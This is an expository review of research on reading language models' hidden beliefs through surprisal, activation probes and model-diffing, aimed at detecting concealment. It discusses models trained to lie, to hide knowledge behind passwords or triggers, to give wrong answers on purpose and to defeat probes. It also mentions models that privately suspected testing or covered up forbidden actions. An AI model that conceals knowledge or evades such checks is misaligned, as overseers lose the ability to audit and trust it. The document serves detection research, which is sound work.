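One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 had two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

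| Score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on activations | 8 of 8 |

The full study used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it was missing. On average, K was 40 percent higher for the probe than for the best external score. For example, if the external score ordered 50 percent of the pairs correctly, a probe with a K 40 percent higher would order 70 percent correctly. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

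The best external score was always the probability of "True", which requires asking the model a question. A tester who measured only the probabilities of the answers would have found a larger gap and credited the model with more hidden knowledge.

For about 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. These omissions limit how useful the hidden knowledge is. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21 to 24 percent, whereas it would have reached 32 percent if the missing correct answers had been added.

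### Why probes do better than answers

Probes had outperformed answers in earlier work too, and some researchers had taken this as a sign that models say things they "know" to be false. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at where the two methods disagree. They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

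| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. When the model could not answer a question reliably, it often gave a wrong answer with high confidence, while the probe gave close to even odds. On BoolQ and SciQ, the two methods rarely disagreed with confidence, and the model's answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Combining the methods helped in four of six cases, so each captured some information the other missed.

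Only the CREAK dataset had many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model was confidently wrong. But the models' accuracy on CREAK was at chance level, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would change the result.

The researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers to see how much the probes gained from their labelled examples. The trained model's answers beat the probe's on SciQ and CREAK, but not on BoolQ. Gekhman and colleagues' probe had a similar advantage because it learned from a separate set of about 2,000 questions.

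Villuri and colleagues traced most of the gap in their logic test to the cut-off for answering "yes". A model answers yes when its margin in favour of "yes" is above zero. In the small Qwen model, valid conclusions usually had larger margins than invalid ones, but every margin was above zero. Moving the cut-off to a value fitted on other problems raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without using the activations. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because they shifted the margins down. In a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

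A shifted cut-off matters less in a surprise test because the test compares two scores. It also cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, which depends only on how answers to the same question are ranked. Their result is therefore better evidence that activations contain something the output lacks, although the probe's training could still account for part of the gap.

### Similar predictions, different computations

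Activations can also differ where outputs agree. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared how three small models arrive at their word probabilities. Two of them, GPT-2 and Pythia, gave very similar probabilities (a correlation of 0.92) to the words people had used to complete about 3,000 sentences.

The researchers then applied each model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to its earlier layers. The probabilities of the words people chose rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia but changed sharply just before the output in GPT-2. Pythia's top guesses in its early layers were mostly strings of brackets and other symbols, while GPT-2's were mostly real words from the start.

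Some of this contrast may come from the method. GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to turn words into activations and activations back into words, but Pythia uses two separate tables, so its early layers may contain information about likely words in a form that the final step cannot decode. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues criticize psycholinguists who treat surprisal from different models as interchangeable when explaining human reading. Their results also matter for surprise tests, because two models may arrive at the same surprisal in different ways, and a tester cannot tell from the score alone what an expectation is based on.

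### Competing beliefs during generation

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tracked two competing answers while a model reasoned in writing. For example, a prompt might say that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital.

To see which answer the activations encoded, the researchers copied them into a second run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, this counted towards Paris. They repeated this across many layers and points in the reasoning, and subtracted the share of cases that mentioned the false answer from the share that mentioned the model's original one. The median scores on factual questions were:

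| What the prompt added | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, credited to a Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, and an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A more reliable source made the false answer more prominent, and the scores also correlated with the model's final answer. But the model discussed both answers as it reasoned, so the scores may partly reflect which one it was writing about. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave a comparison with the written reasoning to future work.

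They also define a belief by its role in guiding what the model does, whether or not the model treats it as true. On this definition, a model can count as believing that the capital is New York because it is following an instruction to say so. The scores are therefore better evidence of which answer is guiding the model's output than of which answer the model treats as true.

### What else a probe could be reading

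The main objection to probes is that they may detect something that only correlates with the target, or something in the activations that doesn't affect the model's behavior.

The first problem is common. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe picked a correct answer out of four for 34 of 39 questions, against 23 expected by chance. But a method that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final line, succeeded on 35. Villuri and colleagues' probe still had an AUC of 0.82 when they removed the premises from the prompt, so much of its success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. When valid and invalid conclusions used the same words in different roles, however, removing the premises cut the AUC from 0.92 to 0.59, so the probe did depend on the logic for those sentences.

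Probes for truth have a similar weakness. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, in which case they would add little to surprisal. According to earlier work described in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe trained on cases where a model answers truthfully could be detecting either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, since the two are the same.

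Testing a probe on a new kind of material can rule out some of these explanations, because a probe that has learned a quirk of its training sentences should fail on sentences without it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but did little better than chance when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of material together worked on all of them. Failure on new material therefore does not prove that a model lacks a general signal, because the probe may have learned a narrower one. Success is also limited evidence, because a probe that relies on a confound present in both the old and the new material can still succeed.

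Researchers can test whether a model uses information in its activations by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Ying and colleagues did this with a Llama model and questions that each had one right and one wrong answer. Pushing the activations along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer. Pushing them along the general direction slightly reduced that preference, even though this direction could identify true statements of every kind. So a direction can help researchers detect true statements even if the model doesn't rely on it.

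Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added activations that encoded the answer a model had not chosen. This shifted the model's final preference towards that answer in 67 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A case counted even if the preference shifted without reversing.

Lepori and colleagues also steered two models with their directions. Gemma 2 normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon". A push towards the impossible changed this to "song", and a push towards the inconceivable changed it to "smile". Across 30 sentence openings, the continuations became more surprising as the push went from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, as expected. However, a large enough push in almost any direction might make a model's text stranger, and the study compared the steered text only with the unaltered model's. Random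 pushes of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from the directions themselves.

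## Finding gaps between what a model says and what it holds

Many of the gaps described so far have innocent causes. A model may handle a question badly, or have little access to its own probabilities. A tester who suspects that a model is concealing something needs to check a specific claim. A surprise test can do this if the claim determines which outcome should be surprising.

### The claim-and-outcome test

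Suppose a model tells a customer that a certain battery, the Norvik 5, never overheats. The tester records this claim, then gives the model a new text that does not contain it: "After an hour on the charger, the Norvik 5 was". If the model expects what it said, "hot" should have a higher surprisal than "cool". The tester calculates

contrast = S(contradicting outcome) − S(fitting outcome)

score = contrast in the test text − contrast in a neutral text

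The neutral text corrects for general differences between the two words, as it did for answer options. Here it could be the same sentence about "the battery". With illustrative numbers:

| Text | "hot" | "cool" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the Norvik 5 | 3.0 bits | 5.5 bits | −2.5 bits |
| Neutral | 4.0 bits | 4.5 bits | −0.5 bits |

The score is −2.5 − (−0.5) = −2.0 bits. The probability of "hot" relative to "cool" is therefore four times (2²) what it is in the neutral text, so the model's expectation shifts toward "hot", contrary to its claim. A score near zero would mean the model expects nothing special of this battery. In that case, it may have made up the claim rather than hidden what it expects.

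The model's claim must be removed from the context because it would shift the model's predictions, as the false premise about Malta's capital did in Shi and colleagues' test. If the denial stayed in, it could make "hot" surprising whatever the model otherwise expects, and a false claim would look sincere. If the conversation reads like a story about a dishonest salesman, the denial could instead make "hot" less surprising, and a sincere claim would look insincere.

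Asking a model what it believes can create the belief the tester is looking for. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises this objection to a study in which models played a guessing game. The study's researchers branched the conversation at different turns, asked the model which secret it had chosen, and treated its answer as its belief. But the answer may show only what the model favoured when asked, and the model may not have settled on any secret before then.

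If the model learned about the battery from a document in the original conversation, a tester who uses a fresh context has to copy the document into it and leave out the claim. Keeping everything before the claim preserves more of the original setting, but also keeps whatever pushed the model towards a false answer.

No published study appears to have run this test in full, so the evidence comes from related methods. Surprisal may give more direct access to a model's implicit beliefs, but Katz calls this a speculative conjecture that needs targeted investigation.

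*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) includes one of the closest checks to a surprise test, used on models trained to keep secrets. Some of these models assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, one of them wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. On new tasks where gender was relevant, the models acted on the learned assumption or mentioned it in their reasoning in 60 percent of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78 percent for Qwen 3.6. A surprise test could instead compare the surprisals of "allée" and "allé", which might reveal a lean towards the feminine even when the model writes the masculine.

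Smolin and Wilder also compared claims with actions by telling models how probable something had to be before they should act, then working out the probability at which the models actually acted. In the strongest models, the two probabilities largely agreed. A mismatch would not prove dishonesty, because a model may act without first settling on a probability and applying the rule to it.

### A test of recognition

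Forensic examiners use the Concealed Information Test on suspects who deny knowing about a crime. The examiner presents a true detail, such as what the thief took, among plausible decoys. A suspect who recognises the true detail should respond to it more strongly. Dingeto (2026) applies the same idea to a model's activations in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*.

The probe uses multiple-choice questions and reads the activations at the end of each option. Its direction is another difference of means, calculated from questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything:

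w = average of (a for the correct option − mean a for the wrong options)

For a new question, the tester projects each option's activations onto w and takes the option with the highest projection to be the one the model represents as correct.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to answer questions wrongly on purpose. The probe identified the correct answer with 0.70 to 0.87 accuracy, where guessing among four options would give 0.25. On questions the models could not answer correctly even when answering honestly, its accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40.

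With only two options, a probe could score well on this task by detecting the answer the model was about to give and choosing the other one. One such probe scored 0.985. Dingeto therefore used more than two options, fitted the direction on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The two-option probe fell to chance in the corresponding test, while the recognition probe still worked.

When Dingeto added the direction to a wrong option's activations, Gemma 2 chose that option 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions. So the model seems to use this information, but the rate is low enough that other factors may also influence its choice.

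The probe measures recognition rather than surprise, because no option is an event that breaks an expectation and the answer the model knows gets the high score. But the comparison has the same purpose as a matched pair, since the options answer the same question and differ in whether they fit what the model has learned.

To detect concealment, an auditor needs a score that does not require the correct answer:

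D = highest projection − projection of the answer given

Suppose the four options project to 2, 9, 1 and 3. If the model chooses the third, D is 8. If it recognises none of the options, the projections should be similar and D small. The direction for this detector comes from an earlier version of the same model, so the auditor needs access to that version.

Dingeto tested whether D could separate answers a model was hiding from answers it did not know. The comparison was with detectors that use only the model's outputs. These are the AUCs:

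| How the model hides its knowledge | Probe | Outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly only after a trigger | 0.718 | 0.645 | – |
| Answers correctly only with a password | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-breaking (training that disrupts activations) | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

The last two models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which made the concealment visible in their output probabilities. The probe is more useful when a model gives a wrong answer confidently, because the output then looks like an honest answer.

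### Hidden or erased

A model that no longer answers dangerous questions may have lost the knowledge or may only be withholding it. Dingeto calls knowledge hidden if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back, and erased if none of these can. The probe's accuracy was 0.93 on models whose knowledge was hidden behind a password and 0.90 on models whose knowledge was hidden by circuit-breaking. Its accuracy on Gemma 2 fell from 0.85 to 0.39 after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge. That is close to its accuracy of 0.35 on questions the model had never been able to answer.

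The separation was less clean in other runs. Dingeto had one model unlearn only cybersecurity, and accuracy on that subject fell to 0.34. But it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry, so either the unlearning or the probe was not very specific. "Erased" is also a strong word, because earlier studies recovered much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge with a little further training. An auditor can conclude from a low score that this probe can no longer read the knowledge, but not whether the model ever had it.

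The probe also fails on a model trained to defeat it. Dingeto trained a model to keep its ability but hide it unless a trigger was present, and to remove the difference between the correct option and the others. The probe did no better on this model than on questions whose answers a model did not know. Dingeto also retracts an earlier report that a fixed direction could withstand the attack. The method therefore suits models that have not been trained against it, but an auditor may not be able to verify that a model has had no such training.

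### Scoring replies under rival descriptions

Recognition probes need a list of possible answers, whereas the method in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) needs a list of possible intentions. It keeps a model's reply the same and changes the description of who wrote it.

In the main experiment, a post-trained Olmo 3 model was told in a hidden instruction that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to in this situation, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then responded to everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Amram removed any replies that an AI judge could distinguish from those of an ordinary assistant.

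The matching base model then scored each reply twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and once after a neutral description:

Λ = log P(reply | harmful) − log P(reply | neutral)

Λ, with logarithms to base 2, is the reply's surprisal under the neutral description minus its surprisal under the harmful one. Both surprisals are for the same words, so the effects of length and word frequency largely cancel. One reply usually gives little evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 replies.

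For comparison, Amram showed GPT-4.1 and the Olmo model that had written the replies both possible instructions and asked which one lay behind each reply. The table includes two simpler experiments in which the hidden instruction was to love something, such as owls or trains. These are the AUCs over 30 replies:

| Comparison | Base model | Olmo, asked | GPT-4.1, asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or no instruction, text | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
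| Love of owls or trains, number sequences | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Love of owls or eagles, text | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

The base model's result for secret harm does not by itself show that it detected harm, even though asking did no better than chance. A vaguer description, of an assistant with some hidden intention, worked just as well (0.95). That description also perfectly separated models instructed to love owls from models without an instruction, although the owl lovers had no secret to keep. Amram concludes that the vague description mostly detects the presence of some instruction. Comparing secret harm with a secret wish for friendship gives better evidence, because the two instructions are worded alike. In that comparison, the base model's AUC was 0.88, and the better of the two questioned models reached 0.64.

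The tester has to think of the right hypotheses in advance. Given six possible instructions, the base model picked the right one 56 percent of the time from 30 replies, compared with 17 percent by chance. Amram had to leave out a description of a helpful and honest assistant because the base model picked it for almost any assistant's text.

The totals also overstate the evidence when read as odds. If each of 30 replies favoured one description by 1 bit, the total would be 30 bits, or odds of about a billion to one. Amram found that such odds are exaggerated, and that correcting the scores requires samples from the audited model under each hypothesis.

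Amram's method measures whether the audited model's replies resemble what a base model would predict from an author with a certain intention. It does not measure what the audited model itself expects. The method also detected the secret in Olmo's replies when it used Qwen's base model, which had no part in writing them, with an AUC of 0.82.

The intentions also came from instructions, but an auditor is more likely to worry about intentions that a model acquired in training. Amram trained new models on the secretly harmful model's replies and, without giving them any instruction, could still distinguish their replies with an AUC of 0.94. However, these models behaved no more harmfully than others, so the method may have detected an inherited style. Amram also cites a study in which auditors largely failed to uncover a secret loyalty that a model had learned in training.

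### Comparing two versions of a model

An auditor with no hypotheses can look for what changed during training. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that a model gives to possible next words before and after further training. They use logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

Δ = logit after training − logit before training

The researchers run both versions on the same ordinary web text. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the earlier version to the later one, then count which tokens appear on these lists most often. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score in a text about something else, even if the word is still far too unlikely to appear in its output. The earlier version serves much like a neutral context, since it shows what the model would have predicted without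 that training.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score outputs during training, and had then been trained to hide those beliefs. The resulting list contained words related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate" corresponded to the belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it does not belong, and "Kotlin" to one about code in that programming language. Spanish texts produced words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish replies.

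The words indicate a subject, but not what the model believes about it. For example, "chocolate" alone doesn't show whether the model thinks that reward models like chocolate. Some of the matches are also loose. The 52 beliefs cover many subjects, so common words such as "math" or "population" could match one by chance, although a match on "Kotlin" is less likely to be a coincidence. The list could still be a first step in choosing which claims to test.

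Activations can contain similar traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged the change in activations from finetuning over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. When they added this average to a model's activations, it wrote text resembling its training documents. An AI agent given these results was more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details of the training as one that could only talk to the models.

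Models that researchers prepare for an experiment may be easier to read than models in ordinary use. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from training on documents that all share a subject, and mixing in unrelated text removed most of them. Diff Mining worked better than the activation method on models trained on mixed data, even when the data contained twice as much ordinary text as single-subject documents.

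### Models with known beliefs

To test whether any of these methods detects a belief, researchers need a model whose beliefs they already know, and one way to get one is to implant a belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false fact as true, for example that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web documents.

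The researchers then looked for signs that the models believed the fact and weren't just repeating it. A model that believes the fact should use the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, account for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs, and defend the fact when challenged. The trained models generally used the fact in tasks and defended it. Models that only had the fact in their prompt also used it in tasks, but often gave it up when challenged.

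Models held very implausible facts less firmly. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law in physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An auditor might mistake this for concealment, when the model had only learned the belief unevenly.

Probes for truth mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. But when Slocum and colleagues trained a probe specifically to find implanted falsehoods, it detected all but the most plausible. The probe may have picked up on wording rather than disbelief, since the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. Those words could also distort a surprise test, because the model may have learned to expect them near the implanted fact.

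Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, translated activations from a Qwen model's middle layers into the words they pointed towards, then counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The count was higher when the original model's prompt contained a false fact. In a model trained on documents about one false fact, the count did not rise for that fact but still rose for other false facts. We would expect this pattern if the count reflects what the model treats as false.

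They also trained a single model to believe any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. On simple questions about new facts, the share of replies that followed the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9 to 86 percent. Further training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt raised the share on some tests. But that training optimised almost the same thing the researchers were measuring, and they acknowledge that the higher figures may no longer reflect belief. Dingeto's probe has a similar problem.

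Researchers could run the missing trial of the claim-and-outcome test on models with implanted beliefs. They could train one model to believe that the battery overheats and say so, another to believe it and deny it, and a third only to recite the denial. The score should contradict the claim only in the second model. The Llama model with 52 hidden beliefs would be a reasonable place to start, since it already resembles the second model.

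### Are the test models lying?

Cooney and colleagues point out that earlier tests of lie detectors often used models that may not have been lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to say it automatically. They examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed something other than what they said.

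They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning mentioned the secret while their answers denied it. The table shows each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
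| Probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| AI judge that reads the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The judge had an advantage, because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the secret. The first two detectors also did badly when a prompt, rather than training, gave the model the same kind of secret, so they seem to struggle with this kind of lie either way. Part of the trouble was the cut-off for calling something a lie, since the scores still contained some information, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.75 on the trained models.

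The first detector's failure is relevant to surprise tests because the detector uses log-probabilities. But it looks for a general sign of lying in answers unrelated to the lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that such a sign may not exist, since a model might produce different deceptions in different ways. The claim-and-outcome test does not need one, because it measures an expectation about the subject of the claim. It is unknown whether the test would work better on these 13 models.

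Testing detectors is also circular to some extent, whichever models researchers choose. To show that a model is lying, they must first detect what it believes, so they can only test detectors on lies that are already detectable in some setting. These tests would leave out a model that hides a belief in every setting.

### Use in monitoring

Anthropic already reads activations when it audits its models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training improves the reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does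 not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Anthropic also uses activations to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team now prioritises research that could improve safety within about 18 months, including ways to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words.

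## When surprise is evidence of belief

Suppose a language model assigns high surprisal to a story's statement that a dropped cup stayed in midair. A tester who concludes that the model believed the cup would fall is making four assumptions. The first is that the event caused the surprisal, not the wording. The second is that the model expected the cup to fall, rather than having no particular expectation. The third is that its expectation was about cups and not only about what stories say. The fourth is that the model holds this expectation steadily enough, and relies on it enough, for it to count as a belief.

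Matched pairs and neutral contexts deal with much of the wording problem. They also help to show that the model expected something else, which high surprisal alone does not show. A random 20-digit serial number has a surprisal of about 66 bits, but a model that finds every digit equally likely did not expect a different number. Similarly, Baras and Na'aman point out in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that nobody expects the precise number of specks of dust on their desk, but nobody is surprised by it. They argue that a fact is surprising only if it is unexpected and significant to the person. Surprisal does not measure significance, so the tester needs the comparison with "the cup fell" to learn which outcome the model favoured.

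The other two assumptions are harder to check, and they depend partly on what a belief is.

### Belief as a readiness to be surprised

To believe something is, roughly, to take it to be the case, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Some philosophers think belief is nothing more than a set of dispositions. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. They will tend to say so, look in the fridge when they want a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, and feel surprised if they find none. On this view, the readiness to be surprised is part of the belief, not just a symptom of it. A person can have this readiness without ever mentioning the beer, and someone who denies having any may still be surprised by an empty fridge.

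In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson argues that a creature that could never be surprised would have no thoughts at all. He distinguishes being surprised from being startled. Someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised, and this requires him to notice the contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. To notice that, he must have a belief about a belief.

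Surprisal does not involve this contrast. The tester calculates it from the probability the model assigned to a word before the word appeared, so it is the same whether or not the model registers that its prediction failed. In Davidson's terms, it is closer to being startled. His argument would support a stronger conclusion only if the model went on to treat its earlier expectation as a mistake.

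Schwitzgebel's account has a similar gap, because he thinks genuine belief also involves conscious experience, including feelings of surprise. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he therefore defines "belief*", which excludes consciousness. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often relies on this where relevant, rarely contradicts it or what follows from it, and keeps to it unless given new evidence.

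A high surprisal for "Tokyo" fits that pattern but is only a small part of it. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then counted along the row and concluded that the answer was cobalt. A model like that might well assign "cobalt" a lower surprisal than "iron" and still be too inconsistent to count as believing that cobalt is the answer.

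### Predicting text or holding something true

The main argument against reading beliefs from surprisal is that language models predict words. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) quote a version by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. He argues that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which others. It may contain knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but it does not judge anything to be true or false.

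Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses. An investor may care only about making a profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to do that. Similarly, a model might keep track of what is true because doing so helps it predict what people write. They don't conclude that models have beliefs, since a system can sometimes do well without tracking the truth, and they regard the question as largely empirical.

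This is a good answer to Shanahan, but it does not rescue a simple surprise test. Even a model that tracks the truth should predict a falsehood where people are likely to write one. Take the myth that goldfish remember things for only three seconds, when in fact they can remember for months. A tester could put the same unfinished sentence, "A goldfish can remember things for about three", into a forum post and a textbook. With illustrative numbers:

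| Text | "seconds" | "months" | "months" minus "seconds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 0.3 bits | 4.3 bits | +4 bits |
| Textbook | 3.3 bits | 1.3 bits | −2 bits |

The myth is 16 times as probable as the truth in the forum post, and the truth is 4 times as probable as the myth in the textbook. A tester who used only the forum post would conclude that the model believes the myth. But both predictions may be correct about what people write in each kind of text. A model would produce these numbers if it had learned the truth about goldfish and what forum users tend to write, or if it had learned only which phrase goes with which kind of text.

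The textbook score may not reflect the model's real opinion, because textbooks repeat errors too. Levinstein and Herrmann found the statement that humans have five senses, which they note is not clearly true, in a dataset that researchers had used to train probes for truth. A low surprisal for "five" in a biology textbook may show only that the model can predict what biology textbooks say.

A better test would measure surprise at events instead of claims. Suppose each text goes on to describe a goldfish that learned to press a lever for food and got the lever back after a week. A model that expects goldfish to remember should show more surprise if the fish ignores the lever than if it presses it, even after a forum user has repeated the myth that goldfish have short memories. One such story would not be enough, because people who believe the myth may also invent anecdotes that fit it. If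 the model showed the same expectation with several kinds of narrator, it would be hard to explain as a prediction about any one of them.

The same problem arises when a model voices a character. A model playing a medieval astronomer should expect the sun to go around the earth, so its surprisal reflects the astronomer's beliefs. Smolin and Wilder discuss whether beliefs belong to a model as a whole, to a persona it adopts, or to an instance (the model together with the text in its context). They had two models reason about the same case five separate times without settling on a probability, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

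Evidence from one piece of reasoning usually helped predict the responses after another, so instances of the same model share some beliefs. But they form others as they reason, so a tester has to try many contexts before drawing conclusions about the model as a whole.

### Why there was "still no lie detector"

Levinstein and Herrmann found that two methods of reading beliefs from a model's activations failed on Meta's LLaMA 30B. The methods were meant to detect what the model treats as true, separately from what it expects to read next.

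Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann's versions of these probes classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific statements correctly without having been trained on that subject. When the statements contained a negation, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this accuracy to only 53 to 60 percent.

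The other method, by Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It looks for a probe whose outputs for a statement and its negation are far apart and satisfy

p(statement) + p(negation) ≈ 1

as the probabilities of a claim and its opposite should. A probe can also satisfy this by detecting the word "not" and giving every negated sentence a value near 0 and every other sentence a value near 1. In two of the three layers that Levinstein and Herrmann tried, the probes did just that. Accuracy across their experiments was 50 to 57 percent, where 50 is the lowest possible.

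More varied training sentences might solve the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann also make an argument that does not depend on that problem. The probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to 1, so consistency cannot distinguish truth from that property. Labels have a similar limit because researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and those are mostly statements that people commonly believe and textbooks assert.

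Surprisal needs no labels, but the same objection applies to it, because what people usually write is true on most topics. It can also fail on negation, as in Shi and colleagues' example of John and the kitchen.

Later work answered part of this criticism. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a study by Marks and Tegmark in which sufficiently large models had a direction in their activations that separated true statements from false ones, including in new datasets. Changing the activations could also make a model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse. Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one for truth in general and another that depends on whether the sentence is negated. This would explain the earlier failures, because a probe trained only on sentences without negation cannot distinguish the two directions.

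These replies are convincing about negation but less convincing about the broader argument. As Friedman and Duede point out, a probe that handles "not" correctly could still be tracking what experts widely accept.

### Four criteria for belief

The failures of these probes led the same two philosophers to set out what a better one should find. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief. Each is a matter of degree. The last column of this table applies them to surprise tests:

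| Criterion | What it requires | What a surprise test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Many matched pairs with settled answers |
| Coherence | It stays consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations of claims | The same claim in several forms |
| Uniformity | The same representation works across different subjects | Pairs from many subjects, and access to activations |
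| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | A change to the activations and a check on what it affects |

A single surprise score gives one data point on accuracy and none on the other three criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They do not require a model to be right about everything, just as someone interpreting a stranger's language would not start with the stranger's views on a difficult subject like monetary policy.

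Several surprise scores together can test coherence. If "Tokyo" is surprising after "The capital of France is", then "Paris" should be surprising after "The capital of France is not". Smolin and Wilder tested a different kind of coherence by presenting the same decision in three ways. Acting when the chance of an event is above 33 percent should be equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and to accepting a bet at 2 to 1. Weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability. In the strongest models this difference largely disappeared, and the probability they stated in answer to one question had more than 90 percent of the predictive value of all their other responses combined. At least on these tasks, the strongest models of 2026 seem much more coherent than the one that was split between iron and cobalt.

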